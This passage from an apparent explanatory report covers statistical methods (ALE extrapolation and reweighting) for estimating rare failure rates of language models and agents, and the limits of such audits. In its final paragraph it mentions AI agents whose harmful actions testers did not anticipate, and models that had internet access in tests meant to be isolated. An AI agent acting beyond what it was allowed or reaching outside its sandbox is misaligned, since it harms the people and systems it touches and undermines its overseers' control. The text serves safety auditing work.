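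Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates of versions of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model. ALE's extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts for 37 of the rates, including some of only a few in 100,000. The 29 rates for short expressions were mostly easy to estimate. The other 12 were for longer pieces of code that could fail in several ways. Of those 12 estimates, one was about eight times too low, one was five times too high, and the rest were within a factor of three.

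Reweighting gave the more accurate estimates for the longer code when the sample contained nearly all the ways to fail, but it could be far off when the sample contained few or none of them. In one such task, its estimate was almost 80 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high. An auditor can't tell from the sample which situation applies, because that requires the direct counts that ALE is meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but both could be wrong even if they agree.

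The validation also covers only failures common enough to count, as each reference rate is based on at least five observed failures. Nobody has checked whether the extrapolation remains accurate at failure rates of one in a billion.

### From one prompt to a working agent

Both sets of experiments used fixed prompts, while an agent in use receives many different ones. Its overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each prompt, weighted by how often the prompt occurs. Suppose the failure rate is one in a billion for ordinary prompts, but one in 1,000 for a rare kind that makes up one in 100,000 prompts. The overall rate is then about 11 in a billion, and over 90% of it comes from the rare prompts. An auditor who tests only an ordinary prompt would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of 11, even with an accurate estimator. The auditor can use the log to measure how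 often each kind of prompt occurs, but only for the kinds they have thought to distinguish.

Long runs also make importance sampling harder, because small differences multiply, as they do in the weights for whole trajectories. If the ratios are independent, an average squared ratio of 1.001 per token hardly matters over 50 tokens but makes the estimate useless over 100,000. ALE's extrapolation doesn't need these weights, but Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on short pieces of code, without tools or replies from other systems.

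Both methods also require the auditor to define the failure before sampling. AISI did not anticipate the extent or severity of what its agents did, so it could hardly have defined that failure in advance. It could define it now, but an altered agent that fails in half of its runs is dangerous if its tools can reach real systems. The auditor would have to run the agent in an isolated environment and verify the isolation independently, since Anthropic's models had internet access for months in tests that were supposed to have none.
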